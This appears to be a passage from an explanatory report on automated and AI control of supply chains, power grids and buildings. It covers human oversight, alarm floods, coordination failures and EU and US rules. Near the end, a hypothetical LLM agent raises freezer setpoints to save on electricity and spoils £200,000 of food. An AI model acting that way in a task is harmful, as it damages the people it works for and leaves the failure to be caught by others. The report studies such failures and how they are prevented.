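| Model, after seeing the rule's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Model, with optional guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, after seeing both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.534 |

People did best when they had the model's advice and made the decision themselves. Those who only gave the model occasional guidance scored 0.464, compared with 0.482 for the model alone. That gap is about the size of the margin of error, so guidance probably did little harm, but it had no visible benefit. Baek and colleagues warn that a better model or a better way of passing on guidance could change this result.

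An average can rise without anyone benefiting from the combination. If weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it, the group would beat both the average person and the model, although no player did better than the better of the two alone. To rule this out, the researchers compared two sets of scores. The first, $F_{without}(t)$, is the share of people who would score $t$ or less without the model's advice, counting the model's own score if it is higher. The second, $F_{with}(t)$, is the share who scored $t$ or less with the advice. Then

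$$\text{share who benefited} \ge \max_t \left[F_{without}(t) - F_{with}(t)\right]$$

If 80% of people would score 0.5 or less without the advice and only 35% do with it, the advice must have helped at least 45%. In the three problems, this minimum was 60%, 30% and 36%. The groups were small, and the margins of error extend down to 36%, 12% and 16%. The average gain over the person or the model alone, whichever did better, was clearly positive in only one problem. In another, where demand for a blazer was seasonal and the model already did well, the average gain was slightly negative.

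The players corrected the same kinds of mistakes that the model corrects in the rule. They ordered more when shipments had gone missing and the model hadn't noticed, reacted to sudden jumps in demand, and bought fewer blazers for the summer. Such a partnership depends on the two making different mistakes. If a model misses 30% of lost orders and a person who checks its work independently also misses 30%, together they miss 9%. If the person reads the model's confident explanation and stops looking, the pair still misses 30%.

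A classroom experiment can show whether the division of authority matters, because random assignment spreads good and bad players evenly across the arrangements. It can't show how the same people would perform as buyers. Each player could give full attention to one product at a time, whereas an Alibaba buyer might have had thousands. The players also didn't have to keep it up for months and had no suppliers to call. Baek and colleagues' result may also depend heavily on the task, since they cite a review which found that teams of people and AI often do no better than whichever of the two is better alone.

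### Taking over in a hurry

A takeover usually begins with alarms, and one fault can set off many of them, which operators call an alarm flood. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, on a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the hardest scenario, a fault in the cooling system threatened to overheat the reactor and alarms flooded the screen. Participants had to keep the reactor under control for 18 minutes while a colleague supposedly repaired the fault on site.

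In that scenario, a group whose system prioritised the alarms let the reactor overheat less often than a group whose system didn't. In two easier scenarios with few alarms, prioritising them made no difference to errors. A third group had the emergency procedures on screen instead of on paper, which changed little. The benefit of prioritising is plausible and each group had about 20 people, but working operators might cope better than students with many unsorted alarms.

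Engineers can also reduce the number of alarms at the source. An alarm may switch on and off repeatedly as a reading hovers around its limit. Setting it to sound at 10 °C but clear only below 9 °C stops small fluctuations from triggering it again. They can group alarms that always occur together. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* cites an analysis of a three-day alarm flood in which two main alarms would have been enough. *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms*, which studied operators during simulated storms, cyber attacks and computer failures, recommends linking each critical alarm to the part of the network diagram it concerns.

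An operator who trusts the software too much may not realise they need to take over. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes misuse, when people rely on automation that doesn't deserve it, from disuse, when they reject automation that does. The paper also tests a way to measure an operator's trust, mental workload and performance while software recommends actions on a simulated power grid, but the published pilot had only one participant. Disuse is a problem too, and *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) cites research showing that operators switch off advanced process control when they don't understand or trust its actions.

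Trust alone is the wrong goal, because following an AI's suggestions helps only if they are right. In another simulated control room, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) found that participants who trusted the AI more also reacted faster and followed its suggestions more often. To test whether people notice wrong suggestions, researchers have to include some. A tool's design can also make blind acceptance harder. GridOptions, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes as one of the first AI decision-support tools to reach a control room, gives operators several plans for relieving a congested power line. They have to compare the plans and choose one, and the software doesn't carry it out.

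Operators lose skill because good automation leaves them little to do. If a control room has five crews and its software fails twice a year, each crew handles a real failure about once every two and a half years. The experiments above each tested people over a few scenarios, so they can't measure how much an operator forgets in that time. Amazu and colleagues describe the danger that, when an alarm sounds, the plant depends on people who have spent long periods only watching and have no clear picture of what it is doing.

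Operators may also have very little time. In the earlier example of a city with two power lines, an operator had less than three minutes before the remaining line overheated. In Ohio in 2003, operators had far longer, but their alarm software had failed, so no alarm prompted them to act.

These problems don't mean that plants would be safer without people. *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators’ performance in process industries* cites estimates that human error is the root cause of 60% to 80% of industrial accidents. Such figures include accidents that people caused or failed to stop, but not the ones they prevented, because those left no accident to investigate.

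### The locked thermostats in Colorado

Unlike operators and buyers, householders have no job that gives them authority over the software. On a hot day in August 2022, 22,000 households in Colorado couldn't change their thermostats. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that they had joined a programme that lets the utility Xcel Energy adjust members' air conditioning when the grid is under strain. Members receive $100 for joining and $25 a year.

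When it was above 90 °F (32 °C) outside, Tony Talarico tried to turn up the cooling at his partner's house and saw a message that the thermostat was locked at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C) because of an energy emergency. He had always been able to override such messages before. Some customers reported on social media that their homes had reached up to 88 °F (31 °C). Xcel said this was the first time in the programme's six years that customers couldn't override, and blamed an unexpected power outage in Pueblo combined with the heat and heavy use of air conditioning.

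Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice-president, pointed out that the programme was voluntary and that members had agreed to give up some control. Talarico said he had no idea that Xcel could lock the thermostat. Both can be right, because a customer can accept a condition without reading it, and six years of working overrides would have suggested that the condition never applied. In *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019), Xcel Energy had told South Dakota's regulator that customers in the same kind of programme there could opt out of individual events, but that it would track opt-outs and might change the terms if customers abused them.

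The case for the lock is that a grid short of power may have to cut off whole districts, leaving everyone there without cooling, including people who never joined. A house at 26 °C is much better than one with no cooling at all. How much the lock adds depends on how many people would otherwise have opted out. If each air conditioner would have drawn 2 kilowatts on average, switching them all off saved 44 megawatts. If one household in ten had overridden, the saving would have fallen to about 40 megawatts. Xcel could have made up the difference by recruiting about 2,400 more members and paying them about $300,000 in the first year. If half had overridden, it would have needed 22,000 more members. Records of past opt-outs would help a utility estimate how many would override, though people are more likely to opt out on the hottest days.

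The case against a lock is that the utility can see the temperature but doesn't know whether there is a newborn in the house, or someone with a heart condition. The household knows these things, just as the car-parts buyers knew which new parts were selling, and here a mistake can harm someone's health, so the person in the room should normally make the final decision. An emergency lock is defensible if the alternative is a blackout, but only with a clear warning at sign-up, a maximum indoor temperature at which the lock releases, and a quick way out for anyone at risk. The utility could also keep the override and charge for using it, for example by withdrawing that year's $25. Tenants, office workers and visitors have an even stronger claim to an override, since they never agreed to the arrangement and weren't paid.

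Utilities can also ask customers to adjust their own thermostats. On another hot day, 7 August 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) encouraged all its Colorado customers to set theirs to at least 78 °F until ten in the evening, about the temperature at which it had locked Talarico's. Such a request reaches far more homes than the programme did. Xcel has 1.3 million electricity customers in the state, according to Boston 25 News. If one in fifty complied, that would be 26,000 households.

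### Oversight that people can keep up

Under review by exception, people check a short list of orders instead of approving all million. The software places ordinary orders and holds back unusual ones, such as those for new products, those for more than twice the forecast, and those where an earlier delivery is overdue. If it holds back one in a thousand, a person can spend five minutes on each and finish in 83 hours, compared with 2,800 hours for approving every order. Five minutes is enough to call a supplier, and buyers have an advantage over the software in dealing with suppliers.

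The threshold for approval should depend on consequences as well as strangeness. Checking an action is worthwhile if

$$q \times c \times L > r$$

where $q$ is the chance that the action is wrong, $c$ is the chance that the reviewer notices, $L$ is the loss that this would prevent, and $r$ is the cost of the check. At £24 an hour, a five-minute check costs £2. If 1% of held orders are wrong and reviewers catch half, the check pays for itself when a mistake would cost more than £400. Opening a transmission line or stopping a chiller in a data centre can cost thousands of times that, so a person should approve it unless there's no time, in which case engineers should approve the response in advance.

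Exceptions catch only the kinds of problems that somebody thought to flag. A random sample of the ordinary orders can reveal other kinds. If a reviewer examines 300 of them and finds nothing wrong, the retailer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are bad. The review takes 25 hours, and there could still be almost 10,000 bad orders in a million, so a retailer whose mistakes are expensive needs a larger sample.

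A company can learn from overrides if it logs the software's recommendation, the final decision, the person's reason and, later, the outcome. It can then see which overrides help and turn those into rules, as the supermarket researchers did with unpacking work. It can learn more by ignoring a small random share of overrides and comparing the results. Kesavan and Kushwaha tested buyers' overrides this way, and Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues selectively blocked managers' price changes in an experiment with 32,000 products in 12 countries. Such experiments are suitable for car parts and prices, but not for a grid operator's overrides.

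The share of recommendations that people accept is easy to log but can be misleading. *ORPR* (2025) reports that the retailer JD.com calls this share the automation rate, and that its managers favoured products with a high rate for a 30-day trial of new ordering software in September 2025, so that human changes wouldn't blur the comparison. This made the test cleaner, but it reveals little about products on which people often step in. A rate of 98% may mean that the software orders well or that nobody is reading its orders any more. Planting a few known errors, as suggested earlier for California's outage reviews, would show which.

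Drills give crews regular practice at taking over. A crew that runs the plant by hand for an hour every month gets 12 sessions a year instead of one emergency every two and a half years. Some drills should include a flood of alarms, an alarm system that has gone silent, or a wrong recommendation that the software presents as certain. Engineers can use the crew's takeover times to work out how early the software has to hand over control, and whether a fallback controller has to hold the plant steady until the crew is ready.

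## Many automated controllers acting at once

Equipment limits and human reviewers usually cover one controller at a time. If a thousand homes each heat up on a sensible schedule, together they can overload the cable that supplies them, while each home's records look normal. Similar problems arise along supply chains, where one company's orders are the next company's demand, and among programs that draw on the same limited supply.

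### Orders that swing more than sales

The shop in the milk example kept its target fixed at 40 cartons, so each order equalled the day's sales. If the software updates its sales forecast, the target changes too, and orders start to vary more than sales. This amplification is called the bullwhip effect, and forecast updates are its usual cause. Alibaba's buyers made it worse during the lockdowns by panicking.

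Suppose a shop sells about 20 units a day, takes its average over the past 10 days and sets its target at four days of average sales. One day it sells 30. The average rises from 20 to 21 and the target from 80 to 84, so the shop orders 34 units, 30 to replace what it sold and 4 to reach the new target. Ten days later the busy day drops out of the average, the target falls back to 80, and the shop orders 16 although it sold 20. In general,

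$$q_t = \left(1 + \frac{L}{p}\right) D_{t-1} - \frac{L}{p}\,D_{t-p-1}$$

Here $q_t$ is the order, $D_{t-1}$ is the latest day's sales, $L$ is the lead time and $p$ is the number of days in the average. If sales on different days are independent, the variance of the orders is the variance of sales multiplied by the sum of the two squared weights:

$$\frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(D)} \ge 1 + \frac{2L}{p} + \frac{2L^2}{p^2}$$

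With $L = 4$ and $p = 10$, the weights are 1.4 and 0.4, and the ratio is 1.96 + 0.16 = 2.12. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) studied this ratio for a shop and its supplier in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*. The ratio is a lower bound because many shops also recalculate their safety stock from recent forecast errors, which adds variation. The proof in their chapter *The Bullwhip Effect* assumes the shop can return surplus stock free of charge, though simulations suggest this matters little. The chapter also shows that the same bound applies to the combined orders of many shops that use the same rule and lead time, so the swings don't cancel out across shops.

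A wholesaler who sees only the shop's orders applies the rule to a pattern that already varies more than sales. The factory then does the same with the wholesaler's orders, so the ratios multiply. If the shop shares its sales data, every company can forecast from what customers bought. The lead times then add up inside the formula, and the total amplification is smaller.

| Orders placed by | No shared sales data, 10-day average | Shared sales data, 10-day average | No shared sales data, 30-day average |
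|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 2.12 | 2.12 | 1.30 |
| Wholesaler | 4.49 | 3.88 | 1.70 |
| Factory | 9.53 | 6.28 | 2.21 |

Sharing sales data cuts the factory's ratio by about a third. A 30-day average cuts it by more than three-quarters without any sharing, but it reacts slowly. If sales rise permanently from 20 to 30 a day, the software takes a month to catch up, and the shop may run short in the meantime.

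The effect also appears in company accounts, but it is much smaller there. Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, examined 4,689 listed US companies from 1974 to 2008 and found that about two-thirds had purchases that varied more than their sales. On average, the extra variance was 15.8% of the variance of demand (a ratio of about 1.16), and it was a third smaller after 1994 than before. They used quarterly figures, which hide most of the swings that a 10-day average causes. Companies also buy ahead of seasonal peaks, which smooths their orders. Bray and Mendelson report that Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, in *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect*, found amplification in 39 of 75 industries before removing seasonal patterns and in 61 after. None of these figures separates orders placed by software from those placed by people.

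### Language models along a supply chain

Language models can add swings of their own. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues had an LLM agent play each role in the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s in which a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each decide how much to order every week. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. The researchers ran the game 30 times with the same customer demand.

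In one test, customers wanted exactly four units every week. The agents' orders still differed from run to run, and the differences grew from the retailer to the factory and from one week to the next. Because demand was constant, the differences could only have come from the agents' decisions. Taking the most common of 10 or even 100 answers didn't help, because the models made systematic errors, such as ordering too much after a shortage and overlooking goods already on their way. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also found the bullwhip effect among LLM agents and linked it to short-sighted decisions.

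The agents still cost less than people on average, and the best setup cost up to 80% less than teams of students. But their bad runs are a concern. The small model Qwen-3 4B cost 1,585 on average and 2,847 in its worst run. After further training on simulated supply chains, its average fell to 952 and its worst run to 1,353. That training pooled the experience of all four companies in one model. When each company trained a separate model on its own costs, the swings shrank only a little and extreme orders still occurred. Independent companies would probably have to train separately, since they rarely show each other their costs.

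Sharing the current week's customer demand reduced costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped the weakest model further, but the more advanced models did worse than with the current figure alone. Sharing inventory data helped little and often made the swings worse. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) summarises an experiment by Croson and Donohue in which sharing inventory data with people reduced the swings without ending them. A company that replaces its planners with agents therefore can't assume that the same reports will help. All the results with agents come from simulations.

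### Thermostats that start together

Heat pumps in a thousand homes normally switch on and off at unrelated times, so their total demand is fairly steady. A shared schedule makes them start together. Zachary Lee and Max Zhang of Cornell University examined this problem in *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* (2022), using data donated by Ecobee thermostat owners. In their example, reported by World Energy, hundreds of homes with heating set to come on at 6:00 would produce a peak at 6:05. In a New York winter that is about an hour before daylight, so solar panels can't help. According to Zhang, quoted in IoT M2M Council's *Smart thermostats strain electricity grids*, the spike appears if everyone keeps the same default setting.

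Rives (2022) reports that, according to the study, about 40% of US households had smart thermostats. But few of those homes had heat pumps, and Zhang told Utility Dive, "I'm not saying we have this problem right now". The study uses real thermostat data, but the strain on the grid is a projection.

A signal sent to many homes at once can have the same effect. *Safe control of thermostatically controlled loads with installed timers* (2013) models what happens when a utility raises the setpoint of many air conditioners from 20 to 21 °C. Each one starts when its room is 0.75 °C above the setpoint and stops when it is 0.75 °C below. If 10,000 identical units use 3 kilowatts each and alternate between half an hour on and half an hour off, half of them are running at any moment before the change, using 15 megawatts. After the change, two-thirds of the running units stop at once because their rooms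 are already cooler than the new lower limit, and the rest stop within ten minutes. Nothing runs for the next ten minutes. Then rooms begin to reach the new upper limit, and 50 minutes after the change all 10,000 units are running and using 30 megawatts. Real homes differ in size and insulation, so the surge would be smaller and would fade over time.

Utilities have measured a milder version of this rebound. Ontario's grid operator runs a programme that cools homes slightly in advance and then raises their thermostats' setpoints for three hours on hot afternoons. In *Peak Perks Program Evaluation Report*, Huston, Wallace and colleagues (2025) used meter data to evaluate the nine events of 2024, which averaged about 139,000 participants. Demand fell by 82 megawatts on average during the events, and by 101 megawatts at most. It rose in the half hour before each event, because of the advance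 cooling, and again afterwards.

Prices can also synchronise homes. Blonz (2025) found that Ecobee thermostats that responded automatically to time-of-use prices ran their compressors about 44 minutes (88%) less between 11:00 and 17:00. If most homes in a district did this, many compressors would start soon after 17:00. *Why Smart Appliances May Result in a Stupid Energy Grid?* (2017) uses a simple model in which avoiding expensive hours reduces the peak when 1% of appliances do it, but can create a new peak afterwards when 10% do. The rebound in use after expensive hours has been observed, but a new peak large enough to threaten the grid has so far appeared only in models.

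### Agents competing for the same capacity

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested whether LLM agents could share a limited supply. In each round, three or four agents each decided whether to request one unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. They couldn't communicate, but they saw how many agents had made requests in recent rounds. An agent gained a point by making a request when there was enough for everyone who asked, or by not making one when there wasn't. Otherwise it lost a point.

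The researchers compared the agents with a random rule, under which each agent makes a request with probability $C/N$, the capacity divided by the number of agents. With four agents and two units of capacity, that probability is 1/2. The system is overloaded when three or four agents make a request, which happens in 5 of 16 equally likely cases, or 31.25% of rounds. Smaller language models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds and larger ones in 72.5%.

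Large and small models did worse than the random rule, but the evidence that larger models are worse than smaller ones is weak. The 43 runs also differed in the agents' assigned personalities and the amount of added randomness, and Mori and Johnson report no margins of error. Personality made a large difference. When three agents shared one unit, cautious agents overloaded it in 25% of rounds, about the same as the random rule, and optimistic agents overloaded it in 89%. Several of the models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, were already old, and results from groups of three or four agents are weak evidence of how thousands of devices would behave.

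Mori and Johnson's explanation is that similar models reason alike. If the supply had room to spare in the last two rounds, each agent concludes that it will have room again, and all of them ask. Agents trained on similar text and given the same history are likely to find the same pattern in it, and two copies of a program with identical inputs and no randomness will always choose the same action. For $N$ agents that each ask with probability $p$, the variance of the total is

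$$N p (1-p)\left[1 + (N-1)\rho\right]$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two agents' choices. Suppose 1,000 devices each run half the time on a cable that can supply 550. If they choose independently, the total exceeds 550 less than 0.1% of the time. With a correlation of just 0.01, which nobody would notice by comparing two devices, it does so about 17% of the time. The same reasoning applies to shops. If a thousand of them feed the same weather forecast into the same ordering software, they will all order extra ice cream on the same morning.

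Correlation probably doesn't explain most of the overloads in the experiment. In the runs where all three agents had the same personality, their choices were almost uncorrelated by Mori and Johnson's own measure. The optimistic agents asked too often. Three agents that each asked 80% of the time, independently, would overload a single unit in about 90% of rounds. Making such agents less alike wouldn't fix this, so a designer has to check how often each one asks as well as whether they ask together.

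### Remedies and their costs

A random delay is the cheapest remedy for synchronised heating. Suppose 10,000 homes each need an hour of heating at 3 kilowatts before 7:00. If they all start at 6:00, they use 30 megawatts. If each picks a random start between 4:00 and 6:00, about half are warming up at the busiest time, which takes 15 megawatts, plus a little to keep the finished homes warm. The drawback is that the average home is warm an hour earlier than necessary. A home that loses 200 watts per degree and is 4 °C warmer for that hour loses an extra 0.8 kilowatt-hours of heat. With a heat pump, replacing that heat costs about 4 US cents a morning at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Bendtsen and Sridharan's *Efficient Desynchronization of Thermostatically Controlled Loads* (2013) describes a method that spreads out air conditioners' cycles without a central manager or any communication between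 units. They proved that it works for identical units and simulated it for mixed ones, but didn't test it in homes.

Randomising the timing of actions helps, but randomising order quantities made the swings worse in the Beer Game. Ordering software should therefore keep its quantities consistent and could randomise only the day or hour when it places routine orders.

Utilities can also stagger their signals. Ontario's operator could release its thermostats in twelve groups ten minutes apart. The last group would stay warm for almost two hours longer than the first, so the order should rotate. NREL, a US energy laboratory, includes a similar step, with a two-hour default, in its model of flexible buildings to control the rebound after a peak. However, some homes won't follow any plan. In a test of Californian thermostats that followed changing prices, Bourg, Godinez and colleagues found that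 rejected signals and residents who opted out made the response less reliable.

A rate limit can apply to a whole group of devices as well as to a single one, by capping how much they change at the same time. In the Beer Game, Long and colleagues gave each agent a fixed budget that its orders couldn't exceed. This cut total costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for Qwen-3 4B, which already ordered sensibly. A budget restricts orders whether they come from panic or a real rise in demand, so a shop with a tight one will run out of stock when a product becomes popular. For heating, the limit might allow 500 homes to start in any five minutes, which would require a system to count them.

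A coordinator can do that job. In the game with four agents and two units, it could let two agents go each round, so the system would never overload or waste a unit. The random rule uses exactly two units in only 37.5% of rounds. But a coordinator needs a connection to every device and a fair way to decide who goes first, and competing companies may not want to give it their sales figures. It can also cause the problem it is meant to prevent, because one wrong command reaches every home at once. If the connection fails, each device should fall back on a random delay. Mori and Johnson suggest a compromise in which a language model sets the probability of a request and a random number generator makes each choice.

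Someone also has to measure the total, because each controller's log covers only its own part. For heating, a meter on the local cable or substation can do this. For stock, a supplier can compare the variance of a shop's orders with the variance of its sales, if the shop shares its sales data. Someone other than the company that runs the controllers should take the measurement. In Ontario, Huston and colleagues found that the average saving per participant in 2024 was 60% of the reported figure. Measuring the total can miss a controller that never gets its share. Three of Mori and Johnson's agents went 100 rounds without receiving a unit, which an overload alarm would not have detected, so the operator also needs to track how long each device has waited.

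## Law, official guidance and responsibility

Most of the law in these four domains applies to results. A retailer must pay its supplier for the milk it ordered, and an employer must keep an office reasonably warm, whether a person or a program made the decision. Fewer rules apply to the software itself, and they are strictest for power grids.

| Domain | Rules aimed at the software itself | Rules about the result |
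|---|---|---|
| Power grids | EU duties for AI that protects critical infrastructure | Mandatory reliability standards |
| Transport and warehouses | EU duties for AI that controls traffic lights, or that assigns work according to a worker's behaviour | Road safety, driving hours, contract law |
| Buildings | Usually none, though EU duties can apply to district heating and to safety parts of some appliances | Workplace, ventilation and tenancy rules |
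| Stock | Almost none | Contract law, food safety |

Software that directs workers can face stricter rules than software that directs goods. The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it allocates tasks according to people's individual behaviour. An app that sends fewer orders to slower couriers, as some couriers in China believed theirs did, would probably count as high-risk, while a program that only plans a van's route would not.

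### Which infrastructure software counts as high-risk in the EU

The European Union's general law on AI, the 2024 AI Act, bans a few uses and places strict requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. According to *Recital 55*, such systems are high-risk because a failure could endanger many people and disrupt ordinary life.

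The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain how to apply this category. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, summarises the test as three conditions. The system must be a safety component, it must help run one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and its user must be an organisation that a national government has designated as critical under a separate EU law. The same software falls outside the category if an undesignated company uses it.

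A supermarket's reordering software is therefore not on the Act's high-risk list, because the list doesn't include food supply. That would be true even if one program ordered the milk for a whole country. The supermarket would have only the general duty of any business that uses AI, which is to support its staff's understanding of it. A fixed rule such as "order up to 40" probably isn't AI under the Act.

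An office thermostat also falls outside this category, because the Commission interprets "heating" as district heating or cooling, which a central plant pipes to many buildings. But from 2 August 2028, EU product-safety law could still make an AI system inside the office's boiler high-risk if it cuts off the gas when the flame goes out.

Software that improves performance is harder to classify. The Commission excludes systems that optimise cost or efficiency but don't themselves protect the infrastructure, and it considers whether a backup would prevent the harm. A data centre's fire-alarm controller can therefore be high-risk, while software that cuts cooling costs probably isn't if interlocks and a fallback controller keep the servers safe. This approach gives owners a reason to keep their safeguards independent, but it doesn't account for how often the software relies on them. In the earlier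 pressure-vessel example, running closer to the limit made a burst ten times as likely.

The law may also be broader than the Commission's draft. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, exclude AI used solely for optimisation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that a test based on consequences catches systems that seem to have nothing to do with safety. The draft's chapter on infrastructure instead includes only systems that perform one of the protective functions it lists. A dispatch program that could overload a line by mistake might be high-risk under the law but not under the draft. The Commission can't settle the question itself, because its guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice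 can interpret the Act authoritatively, as its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state.

The Commission's examples for power grids show that the boundary of the high-risk category is uncertain. Its *Critical Infrastructure* page classes software that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about stability or shutdown, but not if it detects them for an operator to check. A control room might use both kinds of software in the same way. The operator's check can't explain the difference, since the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that under the draft, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk.

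The Commission also leaves out a program that warns of impending outages, partly because a false warning doesn't cause an outage. But a warning system can do harm by missing a problem, as happened when alarms failed in Ohio in 2003, and operators who rely on the system are the least likely to notice what it missed.

### What the duties require, and from when

The July amendments postponed the start of the duties for infrastructure systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

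Suppose a designated grid company buys an AI system that detects overloaded lines and disconnects them by itself, and the system counts as high-risk. The supplier, which the Act calls the provider, must manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use by identifying likely failures, such as acting on an outdated model of the network, reducing them and testing the result. The system must log its actions automatically so that investigators can reconstruct them. Its design must let people understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The grid company must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, and keep the logs for at least six months.

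Suppliers of infrastructure systems normally check their own compliance, without an outside assessor. National authorities enforce the rules, and breaking them can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but not infrastructure systems.

These duties don't guarantee that human oversight works. An operator may have only a few minutes to act, and a stop button doesn't reconnect a power line that has already been disconnected. The requirement to manage risks may therefore do more good than the requirement for human oversight, if it leads the supplier to build in automatic limits.

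Many systems will be exempt from the duties for years. Those in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. Operational technology often lasts 10 to 15 years, so a private company that installs a system in November 2027 could run it into the 2040s without these duties. It isn't clear whether retraining counts as a significant change. If it does, a model that engineers retrain every six weeks, as Alibaba aims to do with its ordering software, would lose the exemption almost immediately.

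### The 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

CISA and its partner agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, built their December 2025 guidance around four principles. Owners should understand AI, consider whether they need it in their operational technology, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

The agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because the models can produce plausible but false information. Deciding whether a chiller may start without flowing water is a safety decision, while proposing a less expensive water temperature within fixed limits is not.

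The agencies are less strict about control in general. They don't rule out letting AI actively control equipment without a person in the loop, but they advise owners to limit it because a problem can escalate before operators notice. They also want owners to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control, and to decide beforehand what would trigger the switch. For cooling software, the trigger might be a demand forecast that is more than 15% wrong for an hour.

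The most practical advice concerns contracts. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so an owner may acquire it just by replacing an old controller. The agencies recommend terms that require the vendor to

- explain which features use AI and where the models run;
- tell customers if it finds that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action;
- state how it uses the plant's data, including whether it trains models on them;
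- let the operator switch AI features off.

They also suggest asking whether the product works without a constant internet connection. The notification term is probably the most valuable, and the hardest for a small customer to obtain, because a vendor has little reason to volunteer that its product can give bad advice.

The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025), which helped write the guidance, says owners should adopt AI only where it has clear benefits that outweigh the risks. The agencies state that following the guidance is voluntary. They also note that current AI standards are written mainly for office IT, so owners have few recognised standards to choose from for AI in a plant.

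The guidance from CISA and its partners also covers AI agents, including those built on language models. It suggests error checks that keep an agent's outputs within expected bounds, much as a cap on order size does.

### Rules that grid operators already follow

North American grid operators work under binding rules that apply whatever software they use. After the 2003 blackout, Congress made NERC's reliability standards enforceable, with penalties that can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

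Several of the standards address what went wrong in Ohio. Transmission operators must assess the state of their grid at least every 30 minutes. They must also have a monitor that alerts control-room staff when the alarm software fails; FirstEnergy had no such monitor. The people who make real-time decisions must hold a NERC certificate. If a company gave the half-hourly assessment to an LLM agent, the company would still be liable if an assessment was missed or inadequate.

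NERC has also published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operation, which treats them mainly as aids to operators. Unlike the standards, it is not binding. NERC certifies operators but not their software, so a utility can give them a new advisory tool that nobody outside the company has tested. The standards also apply mainly to the high-voltage grid, roughly 100 kilovolts and above. They don't cover most thermostats, car chargers and data centres, which use the grid rather than operate it.

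Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 is one of the few laws that deal specifically with AI in infrastructure. If AI wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility, the company that deployed it must write a reasonable risk-management policy that takes recognised standards into account. The law requires this policy after deployment, but the most useful time to consider how the software might fail is before it runs the facility.

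### Who pays when something goes wrong

Suppose an LLM agent controls the freezers in a food warehouse. It raises the setpoint from −18 °C to −8 °C for a weekend to avoid expensive electricity, and £200,000 of food spoils. Four companies may have contributed to the loss.

| Company | What it controlled | What an investigator would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of the warehouse | The decision to let the agent act alone | Did anyone respond to the temperature alarm? |
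| Vendor of the agent | The agent's instructions and tools | Did it test the agent with very high electricity prices? |
| Integrator | The connection to the freezers | Why did the controller accept −8 °C? |
| Model provider | The language model | Did it change the model without notice? |

The warehouse will probably have to compensate its customers first and then try to recover the money from the others. Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. If the fee is £30,000, the warehouse can recover at most 15% of its loss from the vendor, however clear the fault. A missing limit in the controller is easy to prove from its settings, but a model's mistake is much harder to prove, especially if the provider has since replaced the model. The warehouse therefore needs logs of the model's version, the information it received and the command it sent.

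EU law requires the supplier of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies whose models or components it uses, covering the information and technical access it needs. The July amendments added fines for breaking this duty. But a company that adapts someone else's AI into a high-risk system takes on the supplier's duties, and the original maker has no duty to help if it had clearly specified that its product was not for such use. This could happen to a grid company that turned a general chatbot into a safety controller.

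Injured people have a stronger claim than businesses. New EU product-liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. Someone injured by a faulty heating controller will have to prove that it was defective, but not that its maker was careless. The rules cover injury and damage to private property, so the warehouse couldn't use them to claim for its food.

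### Contracts that software makes

A company must usually honour the deals its software makes. Nearly every American state has adopted a law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice about refunds from its website's chatbot. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A freight broker would have similar difficulty disowning a booking made by its AI agent.

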